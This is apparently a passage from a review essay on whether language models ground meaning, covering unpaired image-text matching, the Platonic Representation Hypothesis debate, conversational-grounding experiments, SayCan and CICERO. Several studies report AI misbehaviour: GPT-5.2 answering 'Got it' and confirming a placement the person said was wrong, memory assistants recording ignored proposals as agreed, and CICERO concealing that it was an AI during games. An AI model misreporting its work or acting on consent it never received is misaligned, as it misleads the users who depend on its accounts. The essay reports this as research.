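$$\sum_{i,j}\left(d^{\text{img}}_{ij}-d^{\text{txt}}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

as small as possible. Suppose the distances between words are 0.3 for cat and dog, 0.8 for dog and airplane, and 0.9 for cat and airplane. Three groups of photographs, A, B and C, have distances of 0.35 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.95 between A and C. If we count each pair once, calling them cat, dog and airplane gives a total of 0.005. Swapping cat and dog gives 0.035, and swapping cat and airplane gives 0.455. The correct matching wins, but it is much easier to tell an airplane from a cat than a dog from a cat.

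Schnaus and colleagues tried more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. With ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks, a computer can check every possible matching. Most of the models did better than the 10 percent expected by chance. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions or labels, gave the best results, 80 percent on one set of photographs and 100 percent on another. Accuracy depended on finding the best possible matching. In one comparison, two search methods that never found it got only 34 and 38 percent of the categories right on average, while two that always found it got all ten right.

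In these tests, people had already sorted the photographs into categories. For a more realistic test, Schnaus and colleagues had a program sort the photographs into ten groups by similarity, then matched the groups to the ten words. The best combination of models labelled 51.1 percent of the photographs correctly. That is a high score for a system given no examples of photographs paired with words, although it was given the number of categories and their names.

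The method has not yet worked on anything close to a whole vocabulary. Schnaus and colleagues also tested larger sets, drawn from collections of 100 categories, and often matched them well up to about 40 categories. But they used the correct answers to select categories whose images and words lined up well, so these tests don't show that someone without the answers could find such sets. Accuracy fell as they added categories, and computing time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of categories, so doubling the number takes about 32 times as long.

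Developers had also helped the language models by training them further on pairs of related texts, some of which were two captions of the same photograph. The models could learn from these captions which descriptions fitted the same scene, but not what the photograph looked like.

Ramidi and Scharp survey other cases of matching without paired examples. Programs have aligned the vectors of English and Italian words well enough to translate single words as accurately as programs trained on a dictionary. Others have linked recordings of spoken words to written ones, or converted the vectors of one text model into those of another. All of these tasks connect one form of language to another, so they are easier than connecting words to pictures.

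Ramidi and Scharp use this work to answer the octopus argument. They suggest that an octopus with a camera could try to match his photographs to the islanders' words, and so learn what a coconut looks like before he has seen one. This is possible in principle, and Bender and Koller were too quick to treat photographs without captions as useless. But an octopus with a camera is no longer learning from text alone. Matching ten categories of object is also a much simpler task than the one Bender and Koller set, which was to count the jumping dogs in a picture.

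### Do text and image models converge?

Matching without pairs can work only if text models and image models arrange things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that they become more alike as they improve. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. Text and photographs are like two sets of shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either are converging on the same statistical model of the world behind both.

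Their main measure uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, one finds the $k$ other photographs that a vision model places nearest to it. For its caption, one finds the $k$ nearest other captions in a language model. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists:

$$s_i=\frac{|N^{\text{img}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{txt}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and the lists have two items in common, the score is 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text tended to have lists that agreed more with those of vision models. The researchers used the captions only to measure this agreement, and most of the models had never been trained on them paired with the photographs.

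Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations converge. The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the range further. But Huh and colleagues accept that one kind of data may lack information that another contains. Touch could reveal the shape of a red ball but not its color, so a model that learned from touch might never fully match one that learned from photographs.

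Ramidi and Scharp accept the part of this hypothesis that says text, images, sounds and even recordings of brain activity have a common structure, but deny that this structure reveals what reality is fundamentally like. For example, the same basin of water feels cold to a hand that has just been warmed and hot to one that has just been cooled. "Hot" and "cold" may have a stable place in everyone's language even though the water itself isn't both. Their less ambitious explanation for the common structure is that people talk about mountains and trails together, and photograph them together, because they come across them together.

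On this explanation, the common structure depends on how people live and what they notice. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that some of this structure may come from the mathematical methods that turn both words and images into vectors.

### How alike the models are

Several papers from 2026 dispute how much the models agree. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some similarity measures give higher scores to longer vectors even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 12 and 40 layers, that means 480 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

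To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly pair the photographs with the wrong captions, repeat the calculation many times, and count only similarity well above what these random pairings produce. After this correction, measures of how the models arrange the items overall no longer showed much convergence. Measures of which items are neighbors still showed it, though the models did not agree on how far apart the neighbors are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging only on which items are near each other.

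Researchers still dispute whether some larger structure survives. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways at once, in scale (small neighborhoods or the whole arrangement) and in what they compare (exact distances or only which items are close). *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examined one measure of the whole arrangement, which links all the items into a tree using the shortest possible connections. About 88 percent of the links that the text and image models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the evidence from neighborhoods.

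A more serious problem is that the original test used only 1,024 photographs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that in such a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbor because there is no better option. If a photograph shows a car and the collection contains only one other car, both models will pick that one. With thousands of cars to choose from, a vision model might pick one seen from the same angle, while a language model might pick one whose caption mentions the same make.

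With ten neighbors, one pair of models scored 0.135 on the original collection, so their lists shared between one and two items on average. On a collection of 15 million, the score was 0.008, or about one shared item for every 12 photographs, which is still far above chance. But pairs of models that both learned from text, or both from images, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the whole drop. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbors to 1 percent of the collection at every size, the agreement between text and images was stable. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the things within them differently.

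Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Among 55 language models, the trend partly continued when they measured quality by text prediction or simple common sense, but not when they used tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a low agreement score may arise partly because the language model gives very different vectors to two captions of the same scene, and correcting for this changes which models score highest.

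Better captions don't eliminate the difference, however. Koepke and colleagues had a model write descriptions of up to 500 words for each photograph. Agreement between text and image models improved until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then stopped improving. It reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that mainly reflects broad groupings, but only 51 to 58 percent on one that reflects the full order of similarities. Herbst and colleagues also found that text and image models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do. The hypothesis has therefore held up best for broad groupings, which is its least surprising part, since most people would expect both kinds of model to group cars together.

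Even if two models had exactly the same states, this wouldn't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and never be wrong. The paper suggests that researchers would have to look at what the models use their states for, which is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of reference.

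### What each view makes of the evidence

If we read Bender and Koller's argument as a definition of meaning, finding a board or map inside a model can't refute it. But the results count against their premise that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it. The Othello network recovered a board it had never seen and used it to choose moves. Bender and Koller could reply that a list of moves determines the board in a way that people's conversations don't determine what they are talking about, and that Jin and Rinard's model needed inputs and outputs. I think this reply is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about all learning from form with a claim about how informative ordinary text is.

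Piantadosi and Hill think that meaning lies in relations between concepts. On this view, the studies of colors and places are evidence that text-only models learn some meaning, because the models learned many of the right relations. Part of the concept of a street corner is that it is the same corner whichever way one arrives, but the models in the taxi experiment often failed to treat it as the same. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, such a model has only part of the concept, and good predictions alone don't show how large a part.

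Mandelkern and Linzen's account of reference doesn't require an internal map. On their view, a model with a bad map can still refer to Times Square, just as a tourist with a hopeless sense of direction can. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, hold that an internal state refers to something only if training selected it for carrying information about that thing. The Othello network fits their account well, since its internal board helped it predict legal moves. The taxi models are a harder case. Their states carried information about the current intersection but also depended on the route taken to get there, so it is not obvious that training selected them for tracking the intersection itself.

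Harnad could point out that a map inside a model doesn't enable it to find its way down a real street. Bisk and colleagues would expect text and image models to differ most on details that writers leave out. The experiment with longer captions partly supports them, because fuller descriptions made the models more similar. But the improvement stopped while a large difference remained, so missing details can't be the whole explanation. That difference doesn't show that text-only models lack word meanings, because blind and sighted people also differ in how similar they judge some animals to be.

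## Whether language models reach mutual understanding in conversation

When the octopus answers A's message about the catapult with "Cool idea, great job!", A takes the reply as a sign that B has understood her. People can't look into each other's minds, so in every conversation they rely on evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a fitting reply. The way the two parties deal with something unclear is better evidence than one fitting reply.

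Most experiments on this question used post-trained chatbots, some of which also accepted images as input. The results therefore apply to the assistants people use, and are only indirect evidence about Bender and Koller's claim about text-only models.

### Enough evidence for the purpose at hand

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave the standard account in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). In their view, a remark joins the common ground only when the listener has given enough evidence of understanding it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, list the usual kinds of evidence: an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh", continued attention, or a relevant next turn. If one person says "The red mug is chipped" and the other answers "I'll take the blue one, then", the answer implies that they understood.

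How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan call the required level the grounding criterion. Two strangers chatting about the weather can ignore a misheard word, but a nurse who takes down a dose by phone should read it back. The octopus can get through small talk because the criterion there is low.

People also try to keep their *joint* effort small. Saying "the mug by the sink" and letting the other person ask "Which one?" often takes less work than composing a description nobody could misunderstand. A clarifying question is therefore a normal part of efficient conversation and needn't mean the speaker did badly.

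The effort needed to reach mutual understanding depends on the medium. A listener on the telephone can say "uh-huh" while the speaker is still talking. People in a text chat can't do this, but they can reread earlier messages. A speaker who can watch the listener's hands will notice a misunderstanding as soon as the listener makes a wrong move.

### "Here" and "Where?"

For *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, including Alexander Koller, recorded 18 pairs of people playing *Portal 2*. In this video game, two players solve puzzles by shooting linked doorways, called portals, onto walls. In one exchange, a player called Blue faces a wall and asks, "Can you put your other portal up here?" Blue expects the other player, Orange, to know which wall "here" means, but Orange doesn't and asks, "Where?"

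This clarifying question shows Blue that Orange has understood that Blue wants a portal, but not where. Blue then makes a repair, saying that the portal should go "on this wall" and point at the circle, and jumps while facing the wall. Orange says "Okay", and both can now assume that they have the same wall in mind.

Someone with only the transcript would know that the players had reached an understanding, but not which wall they meant. Blue's position and jumping helped show which one. Cheng and Cotterell's limit on guessing a speaker's meaning from words alone describes this situation. Players can't point with their hands in the game, so some shot a portal at an object to draw attention to it. In another exchange, two players facing each other got confused about "right" until one moved to the right while saying "this way".

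### Questions that GPT-3.5 didn't ask

A grounding act is a move that builds or repairs common ground. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. One can tell the two kinds of question apart by putting "O.K." in front, which sounds natural with a follow-up question ("O.K., are you happy about the new position?") but odd with a clarifying question ("O.K., do you mean the new position?").

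One study used 300 conversations between people, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. For each message this person wrote, GPT-3.5 received the conversation up to that point and wrote a replacement. On average, its messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up question or a request for clarification. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9 percent of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8 percent. People asked for clarification in 3.1 percent, and GPT-3.5 never did. When a student said that being leader of the class was like being president or mayor, the teacher checked by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student on the responsibility.

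Part of this gap comes from the counting method. An acknowledgement counted only if the message did nothing else, so "I understand. Here is something you could try" did not count. People in a chat often send "I see" on its own, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to put everything into one long message. The shortage of questions is harder to explain this way.

GPT-3.5 also timed its questions poorly. Shaikh and colleagues measured whether it used grounding acts at the same points as people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost exactly 0 for clarification. Agreement between two people was only about 0.38, so there is often no single right moment for a question. In the emotional-support conversations, when a prompt told GPT-3.5 to ask more, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3 percent of messages, far more often than people did.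 Agreement on their timing rose only from 0.12 to 0.26.

### Chat logs and the RIFTS benchmark

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed conversations that users had started for their own purposes. The English logs came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with several OpenAI models, and from Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI models. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6 percent of their turns, and the models did so in 2 percent of theirs. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. In 45 percent of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

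In a third set of conversations, in which a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2 percent of turns, which makes the models' low rate less striking. The bigger difference was that users had to correct the models in 18 percent of their turns but the human assistant in only 3 percent. Some of this difference may be due to the tasks, which varied across the three collections. The models and the human assistants also differed in how often they over-answered, which the human assistants did in 5 percent of their turns.

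Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, users corrected the model or reworded their request at their first opportunity 12 percent of the time. After doing so, they did it again on their next turn 30 percent of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 percent. Shaikh and colleagues say that failures compound, but one can't tell from the logs whether the first failure caused the second. A user with a vague or difficult request may be more likely to run into trouble at every turn.

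They also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. To choose the messages, they trained a small model to predict, from the opening message alone, whether the user would later correct the assistant, clear something up or build on the answer. They selected messages for which the model predicted this confidently and correctly. An assistant scores a point by asking the right kind of question, or by answering directly if the message needs no question. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification.

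Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, averaged 23 percent, below the 33 percent expected from random choice. They were right on 96 percent of the messages that needed no question and on 2 percent of the others, so they almost always answered without asking. When a prompt told the smallest Llama model which messages called for a question, its score rose to 54 percent. The model could ask questions but needed help to know when. That help came from the same kind of predictor that had selected the messages, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have.

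RIFTS is better evidence of how rarely those models asked questions than of how often they should have. On the prompt "What causes tailbone pain?", an assistant scores only if it asks for clarification, although many users would be happy with a list of common causes and could then say more. The predictor was only modestly accurate, scoring 0.61 on a measure where chance is 0.5. Assistants have also changed since early 2025. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Is That Clear?* that current ones increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer.

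### Twelve baskets, four times over

A classic test that Clark developed with Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs in 1986 shows whether two parties end up thinking of the same thing, which counting questions does not. A director sees a row of pictures and describes them one by one, while a matcher puts a shuffled set of the same pictures into the director's order. They repeat this several times with the same pictures in new orders. People get faster and more accurate because they settle on short names for things that had no names before.

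Zeng, Li and colleagues, including Brennan, repeated the test with 89 pairs in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026). They used 12 pictures of unusual baskets, plus a few extra for the matcher. A person or GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that takes images, played each role. The partners typed as many messages as they liked over four rounds.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
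|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | about 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | about 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

The human pairs were also the only ones whose word counts fell significantly. By the third round, one pair had agreed to call a basket the "scary rodent". Another director wrote "the one we worked hard on last time", which only someone who had been there could understand.

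GPT-5.2 described baskets at length in every round. When it was the matcher for another copy of itself, it usually repeated the whole description back and kept asking for confirmation it didn't need. One person described a basket shaped like a rabbit's head, and GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet. The person adapted to the model by writing "with feet" in the later rounds, but the model didn't adapt in return. In the last round, it brought back "red eyes", which the person had already dropped.

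The worst results came when GPT-5.2 directed a person, with a loss of 15.3 points per round, or about 46 points between the first round and the last. In one of these conversations, the person couldn't tell two similar baskets apart and asked several questions about a band below the rim. GPT-5.2 answered, and the person chose correctly in the first two rounds. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a cat's head instead of the right basket. In the fourth, it described a basket the person had already placed. The person pointed this out, and GPT-5.2 replied "Got it" and said the placement was correct.

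The clarifying questions worked in that conversation, but GPT-5.2 still failed because it lost track of which basket came next and then treated a report of a mistake as a confirmation. Only the second error is clearly a failure of conversational grounding, so the fall in accuracy overstates how much worse the conversation became. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. Its context included the record of every earlier round, so the old orders may have interfered with the new one.

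### The same task with reasoning switched on

In the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, the text it can generate for itself before it replies, to keep the conversation quick. They later tested pairs of GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning, but ran each level at most twice. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 percent in every round and showed no steady decline. At the highest level of reasoning, it was 92 percent in the first round and 100 percent in the last.

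Zeng and colleagues still see no sign of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily and the messages stayed long. The long messages are better evidence for this than the accuracy, since a pair that starts at 92 or 100 percent has little room to improve. With so few runs, and with one basket worth 8 points, we can only say that reasoning probably prevents much of the confusion about which basket comes next. Zeng and colleagues didn't repeat this with human partners, so the figure of −15.3 applies to GPT-5.2 without reasoning and may not hold for a model with it.

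Pairs of different models did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 was paired with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy started at 83 or 92 percent, depending on which model directed, and finished at 50 percent. When GPT-5.2 directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 25 to 8 percent. Two copies of one model may do well at first because they describe and interpret pictures the same way even before they have established anything together.

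Models can still settle on shared descriptions in some conditions. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Cameron Jones and others in which partners took turns describing abstract shapes over 50 rounds. The partners couldn't discuss the descriptions, but both were told whether each choice was right. Pairs of people and pairs of models improved, while mixed pairs did poorly. This counts against Zeng and colleagues' statement that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground", if read as a claim about models in general.

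### Plans that nobody agreed to

Common ground should outlast a conversation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether it does with assistants that remember earlier sessions. In one of their 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without checking with the user. In one version the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on to something else. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. The assistant got credit only if it did both.

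Four small, fast models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-Flash, got 3 to 14 percent of these pairs right, despite having the complete record of earlier conversations. Choosing at random between acting and asking would score 25 percent. The models tended to do the same thing in both versions. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-Flash still scored only 16 percent from the complete record. When the researchers gave it the proposals and said which ones the user had accepted, it scored 73 percent. It could act sensibly on an agreement it was told about, but was bad at working out from the conversation whether there was one.

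Memory can make this worse. Two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored many of the proposals that users ignored and recorded 86 to 100 percent of these as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Chen and colleagues then added a separate record of who had proposed what and whether the user had accepted it, along with a check before any important action. With the complete conversations available, this raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 6 to 56 percent.

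Real conversations are less clear-cut than these scenarios. Chen and colleagues counted 41 percent of the assistants' proposals in WildChat as accepted only implicitly by users, and another 24 percent as not taken up. A relevant reply may show that the user has understood a proposal, but it doesn't always show consent, and an assistant with access to someone's email needs to tell understanding from consent.

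People also use common ground to refer back to things. For *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about recorded conversations between people, such as "What was the color of the sofa in the second house that I visited?" They tested open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and gave them the entire conversation. The best model for each type of question was right 40 to 56 percent of the time in one set of conversations and 20 to 38 percent in the other. People got 87.5 percent right in a check of the questions. For most of the models, the hardest type of question was about things a speaker had only implied. For example, someone who asks whether there is a pink towel in your bathroom has probably seen one in theirs.

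### What a shared view changes

Some of these failures may arise because the model can't see what the person sees. Poelitz and colleagues studied this with a puzzle in which a helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells a worker how to build it from a set of 24. Forty people each played one role, and GPT-4.1 played the other. For half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's board.

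Pairs with the shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly, so access to the situation clearly helps. But lack of access doesn't explain how the other pairs behaved. In earlier experiments with a similar puzzle, human pairs who lost the shared view compensated by describing pieces in more detail, confirming more and asking more questions. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words without the shared view as with it, and when a person was the helper, clarifying questions and repairs became rarer. The drop in repairs is to be expected, since helpers can't correct mistakes they can't see, but the drop in questions is the opposite of what happened in human pairs.

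In one conversation without the shared view, the person asked GPT-4.1, "is that right?" The model answered that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next piece. A person on the telephone couldn't have seen the board either, but could have asked what was in the top row. Poelitz and colleagues had no human pairs, so the comparison with people relies on other experiments, and GPT-4.1 is old by late-2026 standards. The comparison still suggests that asking what a person with the same information would do is a useful way to separate the causes.

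By that standard, "here" in the *Portal* game is a problem of access, because nobody who has only the words can tell which wall Blue means. A camera or a clarifying question would solve it. The baskets are not a problem of access, because GPT-5.2 had pictures of them and the whole conversation, as the human players did. Nor are the ignored proposals, because the evidence was in the text. When models had the complete record, Chen and colleagues traced 71 percent of their errors to available evidence that the models didn't use.

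### Training that rewards an immediate answer

Preference tuning, a part of post-training, is a likely cause of the failure to ask. Suppose a judge chooses between two replies to "Write me a resume". One is a complete resume with a plausible career in it, and the other is "What job is it for?" The resume looks more helpful to the judge, who won't have to correct it. But if it has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong one takes the user ten minutes to correct, the user will spend six minutes on corrections on average, compared with a few seconds to answer the question.

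Shaikh and colleagues found signs of this preference in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of such comparisons. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. To test the data's effect, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then on these preferences, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Training on the examples had no clear effect on whether the model used grounding acts at the same moments as people. The more it trained on the preferences, the worse it matched people on all three acts.

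Preference tuning mostly worsened the timing of grounding acts. Follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 percent and clarifying questions from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. In another family of models, trained on preferences from real people, the same method reduced the number of grounding acts by an average of 12 percent and agreement with people by 42.5 percent.

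Text prediction may contribute too. Schlangen (2024), in *Understanding Understanding In General, and in Large Language Models*, distinguishes uses of language by how much context people share and how quickly they can respond to each other. Much of the text models are trained on ranks low on both, such as articles for strangers, whose writers can't stop to ask what a reader meant. Shaikh and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to carry out instructions even before they are trained to, probably because the web is full of instructional articles. If so, preference tuning strengthens an existing tendency.

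Some kinds of training can partly reduce models' difficulty in reaching mutual understanding. Zeng and colleagues describe work by Yilun Hua and others, who trained models to form short, consistent descriptions, which shortened their messages by up to 26 percent. They also describe an experiment in which Zineng Tang and others trained a model on whether its partner had understood it. The model's performance improved but stayed below the human level. Mohapatra and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on artificial dialogues made models better at working out what people were referring back to. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Wu and others found in 2025 that people and models collaborated better after the models were trained to use more grounding acts. None of this training required a body or a new sense, which supports the view that lack of access to the world is only part of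 the problem.

### Questions that reassure too much

Rewarding questions for their own sake, however, would be a mistake. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions first. The researchers had written the assistant's three answers to each person in advance, and two of them broke a stated requirement. For example, one requirement was that the lock be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally and followed the user's choice, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

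People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, against 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52 percent of the faulty answers unchanged, against 39 percent. They also accepted more of the correct ones. Part of the difference may be because the answers they received followed the preferences they had just expressed, while the other group received options at random. But people who had answered questions were also less likely to point out a mistake on a topic the questions had covered (23 percent) than on other topics (37 percent).

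In Clark and Brennan's terms, the assistant's questions were good evidence that it had understood one thing, but people also took them as evidence that it had understood the deadline. A developer who trained an assistant on user satisfaction might therefore get more questions without more understanding. To avoid this, the developer would have to base the reward on what happens afterwards, such as whether the lock arrives in time.

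## Whether language models can predict what actions lead to

When A asked how to improve her coconut catapult, the octopus didn't know what condition the catapult was in, for example whether the rope was slack or the arm had cracked. He also had no experience of what happens when someone tightens a rope. People who call language models "ungrounded" often mean both problems, but either can occur without the other. An engineer on the telephone may know what tightening a slack rope does without knowing whether A's rope is slack. A small child beside the catapult can see that the rope is slack but may not know that it matters.

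The bear example raises the same two problems. To help A, B needs to know what kind of bear it is, how close it is and how long A's sticks are. B also needs to know what such a bear is likely to do when someone waves a stick at it. It is possible to learn from books how such a bear is likely to react, but not how far away A's bear is.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats these as separate problems, as engineers have long done. In state estimation, engineers know how a system behaves but can't fully observe its condition. In system identification, they have to learn how it behaves. A prediction about an action combines the two kinds of knowledge:

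$$P(s'\mid h,a)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $h$ is everything the system has seen or read so far, $s$ is a possible present state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the state that follows. Suppose that, given A's messages, there is a 60 percent chance that the rope is slack and a 40 percent chance that the arm is cracked. Tightening the rope lengthens the throw with probability 0.9 if the rope is slack and 0.1 if the arm is cracked. The predicted probability of a longer throw is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Seeing the catapult would change this to 0.9 or 0.1, but only for someone who knows what tightening a rope does.

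Language models can learn some of what actions lead to from text, because people often write about what they did and what happened next. Zhu points out that next-word prediction is sometimes direct practice at predicting consequences. If a story says that someone cut the rope holding up a sandbag, the model has to predict what happened to the sandbag.

### A robot that checks what it can do

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a Google robot system that got its two kinds of knowledge from different places. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. SayCan's robot could choose only from a list of skills it had already learned, such as "pick up the sponge". It worked in a loop:

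1. The language model scores each skill by how likely its description is as the next step in answering the request.
2. A separate network looks at the camera image and estimates the probability that the robot would complete the skill from where it is.
3. The system multiplies the two scores, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The system adds that skill to the text and starts again, until the best choice is "done".

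Ahn and colleagues trained the second network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output (the skill's "value") approximates the probability that the skill will succeed. The scores below for the spilled drink are invented.

| Skill | Usefulness (language model) | Chance of success now (learned value) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
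| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

If the robot relied on the language model alone, it would try to grasp a sponge that isn't in front of it. When it uses the product, it looks for a sponge first. Once it has found one, the chance of picking it up rises, so the robot chooses that skill next.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan planned a suitable sequence of skills for 84 percent of them and carried out 74 percent successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. These figures are now dated, but the experiment still shows that the estimates of success improved the plans. Without them, the share of suitable plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 percent. The drop was largest for eleven requests that depended on the robot's current situation, such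 as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. The full system planned seven of these correctly, compared with two without the estimates.

The language model, PaLM, was trained only on text, so its contribution is evidence of what can be learned from text. Two versions of the system without a language model to break requests into steps completed 0 and 9 percent of the requests. With some example plans in its prompt, PaLM put finding a sponge before picking it up, and picking it up before bringing it to someone.

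SayCan's learned value function estimated only whether a skill would succeed, not what the kitchen would look like afterwards. If the robot dropped the sponge, the text still listed "pick up the sponge" among the completed steps.

### Moves behind the messages

CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, had to deal with people as well as objects. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and don't have to keep their promises. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain how they tied CICERO's messages to its moves.

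A planning program predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It chooses a move for CICERO and, for the player it is about to message, the plausible move that would help CICERO most. A language model then writes a message that fits both moves. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, for example, CICERO asks Italy for support there. The planner recalculates every time CICERO sends or receives a message. To train the language model to match messages to moves, Bakhtin and colleagues had another model label messages from 40,408 human games with the moves that each message seemed to lead to.

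They also tested how much the board and the plan improved the messages. Experts judged messages for 126 situations. When the language model had only the conversation, 62 percent of its messages were consistent with the state of the game. Adding the board raised this to 84 percent, which cut the share of inconsistent messages by more than half, and adding the plan as well raised it to 87 percent. The share of messages consistent with the planned moves was 76 percent with only the conversation, 83 percent with the board added, and 93 percent with both the board and the plan.

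CICERO played 40 online games without telling its opponents it was an AI. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) doubted that CICERO owed this to its conversation. They ran 24 games between people and copies of CICERO, and CICERO won 20. People entered their planned moves before each round of talks, so the researchers could see whether anyone changed a move at another player's suggestion. CICERO's attempts to persuade people worked 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for people's attempts to persuade one another. People suspected lying in 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages and 7.1 percent of messages from other people, although CICERO seems to have broken its word less often than people did.

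Their players knew they were facing a program, which may explain some of the distrust. But Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO in which only some copies could send messages. With the best form of communication, a copy gained about 0.2 supply centers, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia made a much larger difference of 2.8 centers.

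In CICERO, the planner predicted the results of actions, and it had learned partly by playing against itself. CICERO's victories are therefore weak evidence that language models can make such predictions, though they aren't evidence against it either. CICERO's messages came from a plan to bring something about, so the planner gave them a communicative intent in at least a thin sense. The octopus had no such intent when he wrote "Cool idea, great job!"

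### Text games and web pages

Later experiments tested whether the language model itself could predict the next state. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) introduced a dataset of 76,369 recorded steps from text games. GPT-4 received a description of the game's current state and an action, and had to write the state that followed. When the action caused a non-trivial change, GPT-4 was right at best 59.9 percent of the time. If the mistakes were independent, a model with that accuracy would get five such changes in a row right only about 8 percent of the time. Because GPT-4 was given the current state, its errors mainly concerned what actions do.

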